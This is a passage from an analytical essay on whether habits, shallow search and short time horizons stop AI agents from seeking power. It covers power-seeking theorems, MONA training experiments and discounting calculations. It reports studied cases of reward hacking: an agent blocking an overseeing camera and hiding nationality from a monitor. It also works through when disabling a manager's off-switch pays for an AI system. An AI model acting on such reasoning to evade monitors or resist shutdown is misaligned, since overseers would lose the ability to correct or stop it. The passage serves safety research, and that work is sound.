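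Arbital lists conditions for the problem to arise, which show where habits and limited search would help. The agent must be a consequentialist, or must search in some other way that would turn up a similar plan for the same reason. A purely habitual system doesn't meet this condition, because a penalty for taking keys just ends the habit. The situation must also be too rich for people to list all the similar plans. They can list them in noughts and crosses, so a ban on the centre square holds. A planner that can examine only a few options may not find a similar plan that isn't penalised, so a handful of penalties might be enough. But this protection depends on the search staying small. In the heroin example, a new plan turns up whenever the AI becomes more capable.

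People do something similar with laws. After a government bans a profitable practice, firms that expect no penalty for keeping to the letter of the law often switch to one that is barely legal. A comment below *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes similar behavior in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, Eurisko found a strategy close to the one that the change had ruled out.

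As a remedy, the post proposes that an AI infer general rules from specific bans. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and then a red one. From the bans on each colour, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. With enough varied examples, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, it might even infer that it shouldn't lock up small children. The post leaves open whether this would work. One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about colour. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. For example, if people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is that they come from the button.

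In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul argues that reasonable developers wouldn't build a system that maximises something and then patch it with penalties, because that design is plainly hopeless. Yudkowsky suspects that other designs would end up maximising something too. The disagreement matters in practice for a brain-like AI, which would have a critic that scores plans and a planner that looks for high scores. A penalty that only lowered the scores of particular plans would face this problem, but an aversion that generalised as widely as the robot's rule about vases might avoid it.

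### Why people hold back

If people rarely scheme for power, the reason could be any of the three in the table of tests. Two essays written fifteen years apart give very different explanations.

In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon argues that people are simply bad at pursuing goals. She discusses a would-be comedian who prepares by watching old Garfield cartoons. She argues that we don't need to suppose he secretly fears success, just as we don't need a special reason why an eight-year-old fails a calculus test. Most courses of action don't work, and nothing forces people towards the few that do. She lists steps that would help with almost any goal but that people don't take automatically, such as asking what they are trying to achieve and how they would know if they had achieved it, finding out what has worked for others, and testing unfamiliar methods. People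 spend years training for a career "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. They act from habit or impulse, or do something that feels connected with the goal.

According to Salamon, people who don't seek power mostly haven't found or considered a way to get it. This would support the protective argument, because a machine that planned like a person might be equally unstrategic. Her evidence is a set of everyday examples, and she offers her explanation as a guess.

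In his 2025 essay, Byrnes attributes people's restraint to an inborn part of the brain's reward function, which he calls Approval Reward. You feel good when someone you are with seems pleased with you, and bad when they seem displeased. The brain then extends this to people who aren't there, so that imagining a friend's approval is also rewarding. He estimates that this happens perhaps thousands of times a day. It leads people to follow social norms, and take pride in doing so, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes rejects the idea that people restrain themselves because they aren't clever or reflective enough, and he also finds shard theory unsatisfying.

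Byrnes also thinks approval explains why people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up pleasures now, but is also proud of the plan now and probably tells friends about it. A plan that brings no approval at the first step is so unusual that people distrust it. His example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Most people assume that the person really wants the salary and status, because it doesn't occur to them that anyone would do something others frown on for its distant results. He contrasts ordinary people, who follow norms for their own sake, with someone who follows norms only as long as that is useful and keeps looking for ways around them. So approval would keep people from looking for schemes as well as from wanting them.

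The two accounts overlap. A reader asked Byrnes why evolution gave people an inborn desire for approval, when a good planner would seek approval whenever it was useful. Byrnes cited Salamon's point that humans are not automatically strategic. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the injuries will harm them later. Planning alone doesn't protect people well enough, so evolution made pain unpleasant in itself, and he thinks it did the same with other people's disapproval. He accepts that people plan poorly, but he doesn't think poor planning makes them behave well. He definitely does not expect Salamon's point to apply to artificial general intelligence.

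If Byrnes is right, human restraint is weak evidence that habits and shallow search restrain people. Suppose you start out 50 per cent confident that these limits would be enough by themselves to keep people from scheming. If they are enough, the probability of seeing the restraint that people show might be 99 per cent. If they aren't, and nothing else holds people back, it might be 20 per cent. Seeing this restraint should then raise your confidence to 83 per cent. But if approval would make people restrained 95 per cent of the time even without the limits, the same observation raises your confidence only to 51 per cent.

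Two readers have raised difficulties with Approval Reward. One complained that if it can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other theories don't. The other pointed out that approval matters only when it comes from someone whose opinion the person values.

Byrnes thinks approval is a very weak motive in sociopaths, who make up about 1 per cent of people by his rough estimate. They still form habits and search only a few steps ahead, like everyone else. If those limits were what kept people from scheming for power, sociopaths should scheme about as rarely as others do. Byrnes thinks they don't hold back in the same way, and cites a former boss he considers a high-functioning sociopath, who now runs research at a major American university and has held powerful government posts. One man's career can't settle the point, and some sociopaths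 are also impulsive, which makes them a poor comparison for a patient machine. But on Byrnes's account, a brain-like AI would also be indifferent to other people's approval unless its programmers wrote that concern into the reward function, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

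## Short horizons and the payoff of gaining power

A system indifferent to approval could find the plan for the off-switch, consider it, and still leave the switch alone because the benefit comes too late to matter. This is the last obstacle in step 3 of the protective argument. Its strength depends on how much power is worth, how long it takes to gain, and in what sense the system's horizon is short.

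### Four kinds of short horizon

People use "short horizon" to mean at least four things. Suppose the factory system starts with none of them. It values next year's output almost as much as today's, searches hundreds of moves ahead, has a job with no end date, and learned that job in simulations that ran for years. The engineers could change any one of these features without changing the other three.

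- Steep discounting. They set the discount factor to 0.5 a day, so output ten days away counts for about a thousandth of its value. The system can still work out what will happen next year, but gives it practically no weight.
- Shallow search. They let it look only two moves ahead. It still cares about next year, and its critic's estimates can still reflect next year's output.
- A task that ends soon. They ask it to run the line for three days over a holiday. Every hour of those days counts in full, and nothing counts afterwards.
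- Training on short episodes. They train it in simulations that stop after four hours, then put it in charge of the real factory for years. Whether it looks past four hours depends on how the training treated the cut-off.

(Researchers also use "time horizon" for the length of task that current AI systems can complete, which measures ability and not how much a system values the future.)

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated hopping robot in two ways. In the first, the robot knew how much time remained and earned nothing after the limit. It learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which gained some distance but made it fall. In the second, training treated the time limit as an interruption and used the critic's estimate of the last state's value in place of the reward that would have followed. This robot trained on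 episodes of only 200 steps but could hop for at least a million.

Short training episodes therefore don't guarantee a short-sighted agent. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from treating time limits as interruptions, and notes that researchers often overlook this detail or don't document it. Engineers who relied on short episodes as a safeguard would have to check how their training handled time limits.

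A task that really does end soon has a different drawback, because the agent has no reason to consider what happens afterwards. In another of Pardo's examples, an agent can stay where it is and get no points, or jump into a trap that gives 1 point immediately and then takes away a point per step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and jump, because the task ends before any points are lost. A factory system with a three-day job has little reason to secure the off-switch, but it also has no reason to do maintenance whose benefits would come on the fourth day.

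### When gaining power pays

Suppose an agent can carry on as it is and earn 1 per step. Or it can earn nothing for n steps while it gains power, and then earn m per step ever after. With a discount factor γ, the totals are:

carry on: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

gain power: γⁿ × m/(1 − γ)

Gaining power is worthwhile only if mγⁿ > 1, where m is the factor by which power multiplies the agent's reward, n is the number of steps needed to gain power, and γ is the discount factor per step. If power multiplies reward by 10 and takes 50 steps to gain, γ must exceed 0.955. If it takes 1,000 steps, γ must exceed 0.9977. The hide-and-seek agents that learned to lock away the ramps had a discount factor of 0.998, which is just enough for the 1,000-step case.

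For a task of H steps without discounting, the agent compares H with (H − n) × m, so gaining power is worthwhile if H > nm/(m − 1). With m = 10 and n = 50, the threshold is about 56 steps, so the agent needs only about six more steps to make up for the 50 it loses.

These calculations assume that the agent earns nothing while it gains power. The factory system could probably read access logs and keep the line moving at the same time. If it earned 0.95 per step during the n steps, the thresholds would be much lower.

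| Steps needed to gain power (m = 10) | γ must exceed, if it earns nothing meanwhile | γ must exceed, if it earns 0.95 per step meanwhile | Shortest undiscounted task in which it pays, earning nothing meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 2 steps |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| 50 | 0.955 | 0.901 | 56 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 0.9948 | 1,112 steps |

Impatience therefore protects against slow, demanding schemes much better than against quick gains. Asking for wider access takes one step, and even a very impatient agent will ask if the access is useful enough. Impatience helps more when the gains are smaller. If power raised earnings by only 10 per cent, γ would have to exceed 0.91 for a one-step gain to be worthwhile and 0.998 for a 50-step one. Results about agents that act optimally are similar. A theorem that Thorstad discusses holds for any discount rate, and *On Avoiding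 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier agents might tend to gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power.

The time horizon that γ implies also depends on how long each step lasts. At γ = 0.9977, a reward about 300 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one. That delay is five minutes if a step lasts a second and nearly six years if it lasts a week.

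### When the discount comes from the switch

One reason for an agent to discount future rewards is that it may not survive to receive them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that discounting by a constant factor γ is appropriate if γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step. The factory system has a 1 in 200 chance each week of being switched off for good, so it should multiply its own weekly discount factor by 0.995. But it could remove this extra discount by disabling the switch.

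Suppose the system produces 1 unit a week and γ is 0.99 a week for reasons unrelated to the switch. With a working switch, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.995 × 0.99), or about 67 units. Without one, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Disabling the switch would be worthwhile even if the system had to stop production for 26 weeks to do it. If γ were 0.9, the figures would be 9.57 and 10, and disabling the switch would be worthwhile only if the system lost less than about three days' output by doing so.

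Some ways of discounting also make an agent more patient as it ages. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that a constant discount factor gives an agent a bounded horizon, and recommends weighting the reward at step k by 1/k² instead, where k counts from the start of the agent's life. The agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age. In its tenth week, such an agent would give a reward about four weeks away half the weight of an immediate one, and in its thousandth week it would do the same for a reward about eight years away. Tests of a young system would therefore be weak evidence of how patient it would later become.

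### Seeing one move ahead

Under the plan-until-habit rule, the critic's estimate of the last state examined already includes later reward, so shallow search need not be short-sighted.

Suppose an agent looks one move ahead, with γ = 0.99, and gaining power takes 50 steps and then gives a reward of 10 per step. If the agent carries on as before, it gets 1 now and moves to a state worth 100. If it starts to gain power, it gets nothing now and moves to a state worth 611, since 49 steps remain until the reward begins. It compares 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 with 0 + 0.99 × 611 = 605, and starts to gain power without simulating the other 49 steps.

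In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that an agent optimising a single step acts optimally over the whole task if its score for that step includes a perfect estimate of the resulting state's value. Real critics' estimates are far from perfect, and they discount later rewards by the critic's own γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for half a per cent of its full value, so the agent in the example would not change its behaviour.

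A critic that misjudges the payoff of gaining power may not be corrected in time. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that the reward function corrects the critic only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough for most plans, but too late if the plan is for the agent to send a copy of itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function. A factory system with shallow search and an over-optimistic critic could therefore do lasting damage on its first attempt.

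### How impatient people are

Psychologists usually measure impatience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Suppose someone chooses £100 today over £150 in a year. If they discount at a constant rate, each year of delay cuts the value of money by more than a third for them, so they sound too impatient for any long scheme.

A discount factor of 0.67 a year is about 0.9989 a day. For someone with this discount factor, a project that earned nothing for 1,000 days and then multiplied their income by ten would still be worth about 3.3 times as much as carrying on as before. So a person who looks extremely impatient when choosing between two payments could still find nearly three years of unpaid work worthwhile if the eventual gain were large enough.

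Many people's choices don't fit a constant rate, either. Someone may take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, yet prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. The hyperbolic formula describes this pattern:

value now = amount/(1 + k × delay)

With k at 0.5 a year, £150 in a year is again worth £100 now. But a payment ten years away keeps about 17 per cent of its value, compared with less than 2 per cent at the constant rate. A person who discounts like this is impatient about today and fairly patient about the distant future. They might plan a long project that begins next year and then keep putting off the first day. A brain-like AI that discounted this way might also put off gaining power, which would give some protection, though a deadline such as the manager's audit could end the delay.

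Choices between payments are also a poor guide to what people do over years. Someone may take the £100 because the rent is due or because they doubt that the £150 will ever arrive. Long projects also usually bring rewards along the way, such as wages, progress, or the approval that Byrnes thinks keeps someone saving for a car. Gaining power can bring early rewards too. Each new permission helps the factory system with this week's jams, so it doesn't need patience to collect them.

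A brain-like AI need not be as impatient as a human. Its programmers would choose the discount factor γ, and a company that wanted the AI to manage a factory for years would have a reason to set γ high.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

Some researchers want to use short-sightedness deliberately. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and its developers at Google DeepMind designed it to stop reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with reward that arrives many steps later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now and profit from it afterwards. MONA credits each action only with its own score, as if γ were 0:

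score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action based on how useful they expect it to be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those in which each step makes sense to the overseer. The agent gets no credit for a trick's later payoff, so the overseer can prevent the trick without recognising it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, the agent was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps.

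- Writing code. The agent wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones.
- Judging loans. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the new text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time. A monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
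- Pushing boxes. A simple program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched and ended the task when a box went in. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The camera experiment is the most like the factory, because the agent gains by disabling the thing that would stop it. The agent became more likely to block the camera as training optimised over more future steps. But when the overseer's judgement was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, so improving its performance also made it less safe.

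In the follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original team's released data for a neural-network version of the camera task. In that data, agents cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best agent trained with this overseer never cheated, but it did the intended job only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. The low figure may come from too little training, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million.

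MONA leaves open several ways to gain power. It can't prevent an undesirable action that scores well by itself. If the manager approves each request for wider access because it looks sensible, training with MONA will reinforce making such requests. The agent still has an incentive to make its next step look better to the overseer than it is. The approval also has to be based on a prediction rather than on observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of a model finished the loan task, the agent learned to pass on the nationality again.

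The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would struggle to produce something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which Go experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think carry limited risks. The drawback would probably be greater for a brain-like AI, because its ability to carry out long projects is supposed to come from the far-sighted critic that MONA leaves out.

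### Incentives that short-sighted training can leave

Setting γ to 0 may not produce a short-sighted agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that can change their own future inputs. A news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by making its readers easier to predict. If it gets credit only for today's clicks, it should have no incentive to change its readers for tomorrow.

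The researchers tested this idea with a small game in which an agent plays against its past self. In each round it can cooperate, which loses it half a point now and gains it a whole point in the next round, or defect, which has neither effect. An agent that always cooperates does better in the long run, but one trained with γ = 0 should always defect, and plain learning programs did.

The result changed when the researchers trained many agents at once and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Agents that had invested in the next round were doing better when the agents to copy were chosen. Larger groups and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

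One simple program settled on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, without any copying. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds after it had cooperated. Those rounds had higher payoffs, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting.

Cooperation in this game is harmless, but like gaining power, it means giving something up now for a better position later. A company might run a copy of its factory system in each of twenty plants, score each copy only on that day's output, and every quarter replace the worst four with copies of the best four. A copy that happened to collect a lot of access last month will be doing well this month. The company would therefore select for collecting access, even though no copy ever got credit for anything beyond the same day.

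As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own investment. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the game but didn't work well in a simulated news service, where training with copying made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. This is a small piece of evidence for the counter-case, since the weaker programs did not exploit an incentive that the stronger ones did.

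### Caring about what happens along the way

A patient system might also care about more than the distant future. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from preferences about what happens in the meantime, and thinks a very capable AI could have both. In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines an AI that wants him to have power. If it wants him to end up with power, its best plan might be to lock him up somewhere safe, take as much power as it can, and hand it over later. That plan wouldn't work for an AI that wants him to have power continuously, because he would be powerless in the meantime. He thinks a preference for him to have power continuously does not imply instrumental convergence, or at least not all of it at full strength.

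Suppose again that power raises the factory system's earnings from 1 to 10 points per step, but the system loses p points in every step in which the manager has no working switch. After disabling the switch, it earns 10 − p per step. If p is 9 or more, that is no better than the 1 point it earned before, so gaining power never increases the payoff sum, however large γ is. A system that lost points only if the manager had no switch at the end of the year could disable the switch in January and restore it in December without losing any points.

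A commenter doubted that this differs much from having ordinary goals. He would still call such preferences consequentialist, since the AI chooses its actions mainly for their consequences, and when value adds up over time, most of it lies in the future. He also expected an agent with such a preference to find ways around it, as the AI in the heroin example gets around each ban. Someone who is disgusted by insects may get somebody else to pick them up. Similarly, the factory system could leave the switch working but keep the manager too busy to use it.

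Byrnes thinks this worry confuses sincerely wanting something with following a rule. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one, and doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around. But he offers the example of continuous power as an illustration, not as a plan for building a safe AI, and he still strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about the far future. Such an AI would weigh those preferences against its others. A penalty of 9 points a step is enough when power is worth 10, but if the system found a way to make power worth 100, it would still gain 91 after the penalty.

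## Whether convergence needs an optimal agent

The calculations that show when gaining power is worthwhile assume an agent that adds up its rewards without error and always chooses the option with the largest total. No trained program or person is that reliable. The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking began with the same idealised agent. A defender of the protective argument could therefore hope that these results don't apply to a system that acts from habit or considers only a few options.

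### Counting the possible goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that always choose perfectly. (Alex Turner later helped develop shard theory.) They left the agent's goal unspecified and asked how many possible goals would make it best to keep options open.

Suppose the manager is about to switch the factory system off. If the system lets her, the only outcome is an idle plant. If it stays on, it can choose to make pumps, valves or filters from then on. Suppose also that these four outcomes have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. In six of the 24 possible orders, the idle plant gets the 10, and the system does best to let the manager switch it off. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the orders, one of the products gets the 10, and the system does best to stay on, even though it has no built-in preference for survival.

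Nobody could list every order in a realistic environment, so Turner and colleagues argue by swapping rewards. If the idle plant is best in an order, swapping its reward with that of the pumps makes the pumps best, so the system should stay on. This swap pairs each order that favours switching off with a different order that favours staying on, so at least as many orders favour staying on. Swapping with the valves or the filters instead gives each order two more partners, so orders that favour staying on outnumber the others three to one.

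In the general version, the environment has a finite number of states, and an action's "futures" are all the ways things can go after it. If relabelling some states would put everything that can follow action B among the things that can follow action A, then A's futures contain a copy of B's. Turner and colleagues prove that A is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as B. They also give power an exact definition:

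power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts perfectly from there, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an idle plant has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A running plant that can make any of three products has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

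This result holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but only if the futures match step by step, which a delay prevents. Suppose the system can only stay on by spending a week resetting the line, with no reward, while the idle plant's reward starts at once. Staying on is then best only if γ times the best product's reward exceeds the idle plant's reward. With a weekly γ above 0.6, this is true for 18 of the 24 orders. Between 0.3 and 0.6 it is true for 12, and below 0.3 for only six, so a sufficiently impatient system would usually let the manager switch it off.

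For environments without such symmetry, Turner and colleagues rely on the case γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward and delay doesn't make a reward less valuable. Such agents tend not to stay permanently in any one particular state, including shutdown, which programmers usually represent as a state the agent can't leave. The researchers conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that their agents see the whole environment and choose perfectly, and that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

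### Agents that settle, slip or look at two options

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. They treat a decision rule as something that takes in a setting, such as a list of rewards, and gives each outcome a probability. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some swap turns every setting that makes A likelier into one that makes B likelier. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice, then

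number of settings favouring B ≥ n × number of settings favouring A

The count covers all rearrangements of a given list of rewards. In the factory, A is the idle plant, B is the three products, and n is 3.

Perfect choice is one of many retargetable rules. The table gives the chance that the system stays on under perfect choice and four other rules. An easily satisfied system picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. A noisy system chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(reward/5), so better outcomes are more likely but never certain. A third system draws two of the four outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better. The last has a fixed habit of powering down. Each column covers six of the 24 orders.

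| How the system chooses | Idle plant worth 10 | Worth 6 | Worth 3 | Worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Accepts anything worth 5 or more | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Chooses noisily | 45% | 75% | 87% | 93% | 75% |
| Takes the better of two random draws | 56% | 69% | 81% | 94% | 75% |
| Powers down by habit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

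The average is 75 per cent for the first four rules because they respond only to the outcomes' rewards. Across all 24 orders, each outcome has each reward equally often, so each rule chooses each outcome a quarter of the time, and three of the four outcomes require staying on. Even a system that always picked the worst outcome would stay on in 18 of the 24 orders.

Turner and Tadepalli count the orders that make staying on the likelier choice. For the noisy system, 18 orders favour staying on and 6 favour shutdown. For the easily satisfied system, 12 favour staying on, none favour shutdown, and 12 are ties. For the system that draws two outcomes, all 24 favour staying on. They prove that the guarantee holds for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected values.

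Noisy choice can even make things worse in the case an engineer would most like to rely on, where shutdown is the system's favourite outcome. If the idle plant is worth 10, a perfect chooser accepts shutdown every time, but the noisy system stays on 45 per cent of the time, because most of the outcomes it can choose by mistake involve staying on.

### Search that cannot reach the outcomes

The system that compares two random outcomes is a rough model of limited search, and an unusually fair one because every outcome is equally likely to come up. A planner that prunes is less fair. Suppose the system drops the whole branch of staying on with probability p, perhaps because the branch begins with a large loss, and otherwise picks the best outcome. Averaged over the 24 orders, it stays on with probability (1 − p) × 3/4. This falls below a half once p exceeds a third, so pruning can reverse the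 tilt towards staying on, but only if the system regularly discards that branch without considering the outcomes it leads to.

Outcomes can also be too many steps away for an agent to learn to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other treasure but gets very few rewards. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never learns to leave the first room. It will not train an agent that leaves, however the treasure is valued, so its training is not retargetable to outcomes outside that room.

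Suppose a program can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the trained agent may stay there. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. At least half the ways of valuing the items then produce an agent that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which can explore much more of the game, to be even more retargetable.

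The plan to interfere with the off-switch takes six moves, so a factory system that searches three moves ahead is limited in the same way as DQN. Changing how much it values pumps or valves won't lead it to the plan as long as its search stops short and its critic doesn't assign high value to the steps along the way. The switch is protected here because the outcomes are too far away, and mistakes in comparing outcomes within reach add very little protection. Requests for wider access are within reach, and for those the system is as retargetable as a much better planner.

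### A habit that ignores what follows

The bottom row of the table is harder to classify. Suppose the engineers have run a shutdown drill thousands of times in training. Each time the manager's notice appeared, the system saved its work and powered down, and now the notice alone triggers that response. Rearranging the rewards doesn't change the response, because the system doesn't use them to choose it. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule of this kind "stubborn" and use it as their example of a rule that is not retargetable. Their theorem gives no reason to expect such a system to resist shutdown.

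But the engineers produced the habit with rewards, and they could have chosen different ones. If they trained 24 copies of the system, one for each way of ranking the four outcomes by reward, and let every copy try all four outcomes many times, each cached value would settle close to the reward it tracks. In 18 copies, the strongest habit would be to stay on. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. They show that a simple learner that tries actions at random and then sticks to the best one it has found is also retargetable, although it no longer compares anything once trained.

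A fixed habit therefore protects people if the engineers rewarded the right behaviour. One advantage over planning is that a habit won't change if something makes staying on ten times as valuable next year. But a habit of ignoring the notice would be just as persistent, and it could form if the drills kept reducing the system's output. The protection also lasts only while the habit controls behaviour. People override well-practised responses in a fraction of a second when they have a reason to, and a brain-like AI that stopped to predict what would follow the notice would again belong in the first four rows.

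Between these cases is a greedy agent, which takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward, regardless of where it leads. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has five possible first moves. If only climbing down the ladder avoids death, then a fatal move comes first in four-fifths of the possible rankings of these moves by immediate reward, and the agent will take it and die. The counting argument still applies to this agent, but it favours the larger set of actions, which here is the set of moves that lead to death. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less worrying and less useful in practice.

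So an agent that optimises poorly can still tend to seek power, but only if it chooses by comparing outcomes. A brain-like AI plans by comparing outcomes using its critic's estimates, so the tendency applies to its planning. The only exceptions would be its habits and the options it never considers.

### Goals that come out of training

Developers don't shuffle rewards at random, though, and they would stop using a system whose rewards led it to misbehave in tests. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this by considering every goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training and assuming that it has learned one of them at random. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level behave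 identically as long as the coin stays there.

Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it reach n states that it can return to repeatedly. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in states the agent never visited, so a goal with those rewards swapped fits the training equally well. In the model, shutdown gives its reward only once. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the shutdown reward with that of any of the n states makes carrying on the best choice. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three-quarters for three states and 99 per cent for 99.

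The swap works only if the discounted visits to the state add up to more than one. If the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, γ must exceed about 0.82 when getting there takes 10 steps and about 0.94 when it takes 50. Short horizons therefore weaken this result, as they do the original one.

Two of its other assumptions matter more for the factory. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it optimally in the new situation, but a purely habitual system has no goal to pursue. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. That is a drastic change, whereas the factory is still mostly the same when the manager reaches for the switch. If the engineers included shutdowns in training, the rewards for those states could no longer be swapped freely, and the argument wouldn't hold as it stands. Krakovna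 and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

### What a count can predict

Thorstad objects to predicting what an agent will do by counting how many rearrangements of its values favour each action. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of them would favour something else. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad is lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a system that learned its values in reasonably good training may have had very little chance of ending up with most of the other rearrangements.

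Thorstad also shows how much depends on how the outcomes are divided up. In his "Dreamland" example, the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Similarly, if the idle factory had four screensavers and the system could choose among them for ever, four of the seven outcomes would be on the side of shutdown, so the best one would be there 57 per cent of the time. Either adding screensavers would solve the off-switch problem, or a sensible agent would see that the four are practically the same and value them alike. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, but if that is right, the number of outcomes on each side was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

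The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose argument Thorstad summarises, accepts that capable agents may have some bias towards keeping options open, but the worry about power-seeking requires more than a bias. An agent that prefers to keep an option doesn't necessarily try to make that option as safe as possible. The factory system, for example, might prefer not to be switched off today without working for months to ensure that nobody can ever switch it off. Disempowering people might also close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

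Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because they concern only avoiding shutdown and being better placed to reach one's goals. A system that avoids shutdown so that it can keep making pumps does both without taking anything from anyone else, and a system whose goal was to save whales would count as seeking power in the same sense. Even among the weaker claims, the theorems are much closer to Goal Realization than to Goal Pursuit.

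These objections are strong, but they would apply equally to a flawless planner, so they don't depend on habits or limited search. They are a reason to doubt the theorems whether or not the protective argument holds. Someone who rejects them can't cite the agent's imperfections instead.

Even if we count plans instead of goals, we still need to know how an agent chooses among them. Suppose ten plans would keep the factory line running all year, and eight of them disable the manager's switch. A system that picks one of the ten at random would disable the switch 80 per cent of the time, while one that refuses to disable it would choose from the remaining two. If those two work 90 per cent of the time and the others 99 per cent, refusing lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points. The facts of the factory determine the size of that loss, but whether the system accepts it depends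 on how the system chooses. Any claim about convergence therefore assumes something about how agents select plans, and retargetability is one way to state that assumption openly.

### Where the results predict most

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and Thorstad. He thinks the idea of convergence is partly true but often predicts little. His model leaves out the rewards and discounting of reinforcement learning. Its agent maximises expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events, and has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the final outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly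 might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

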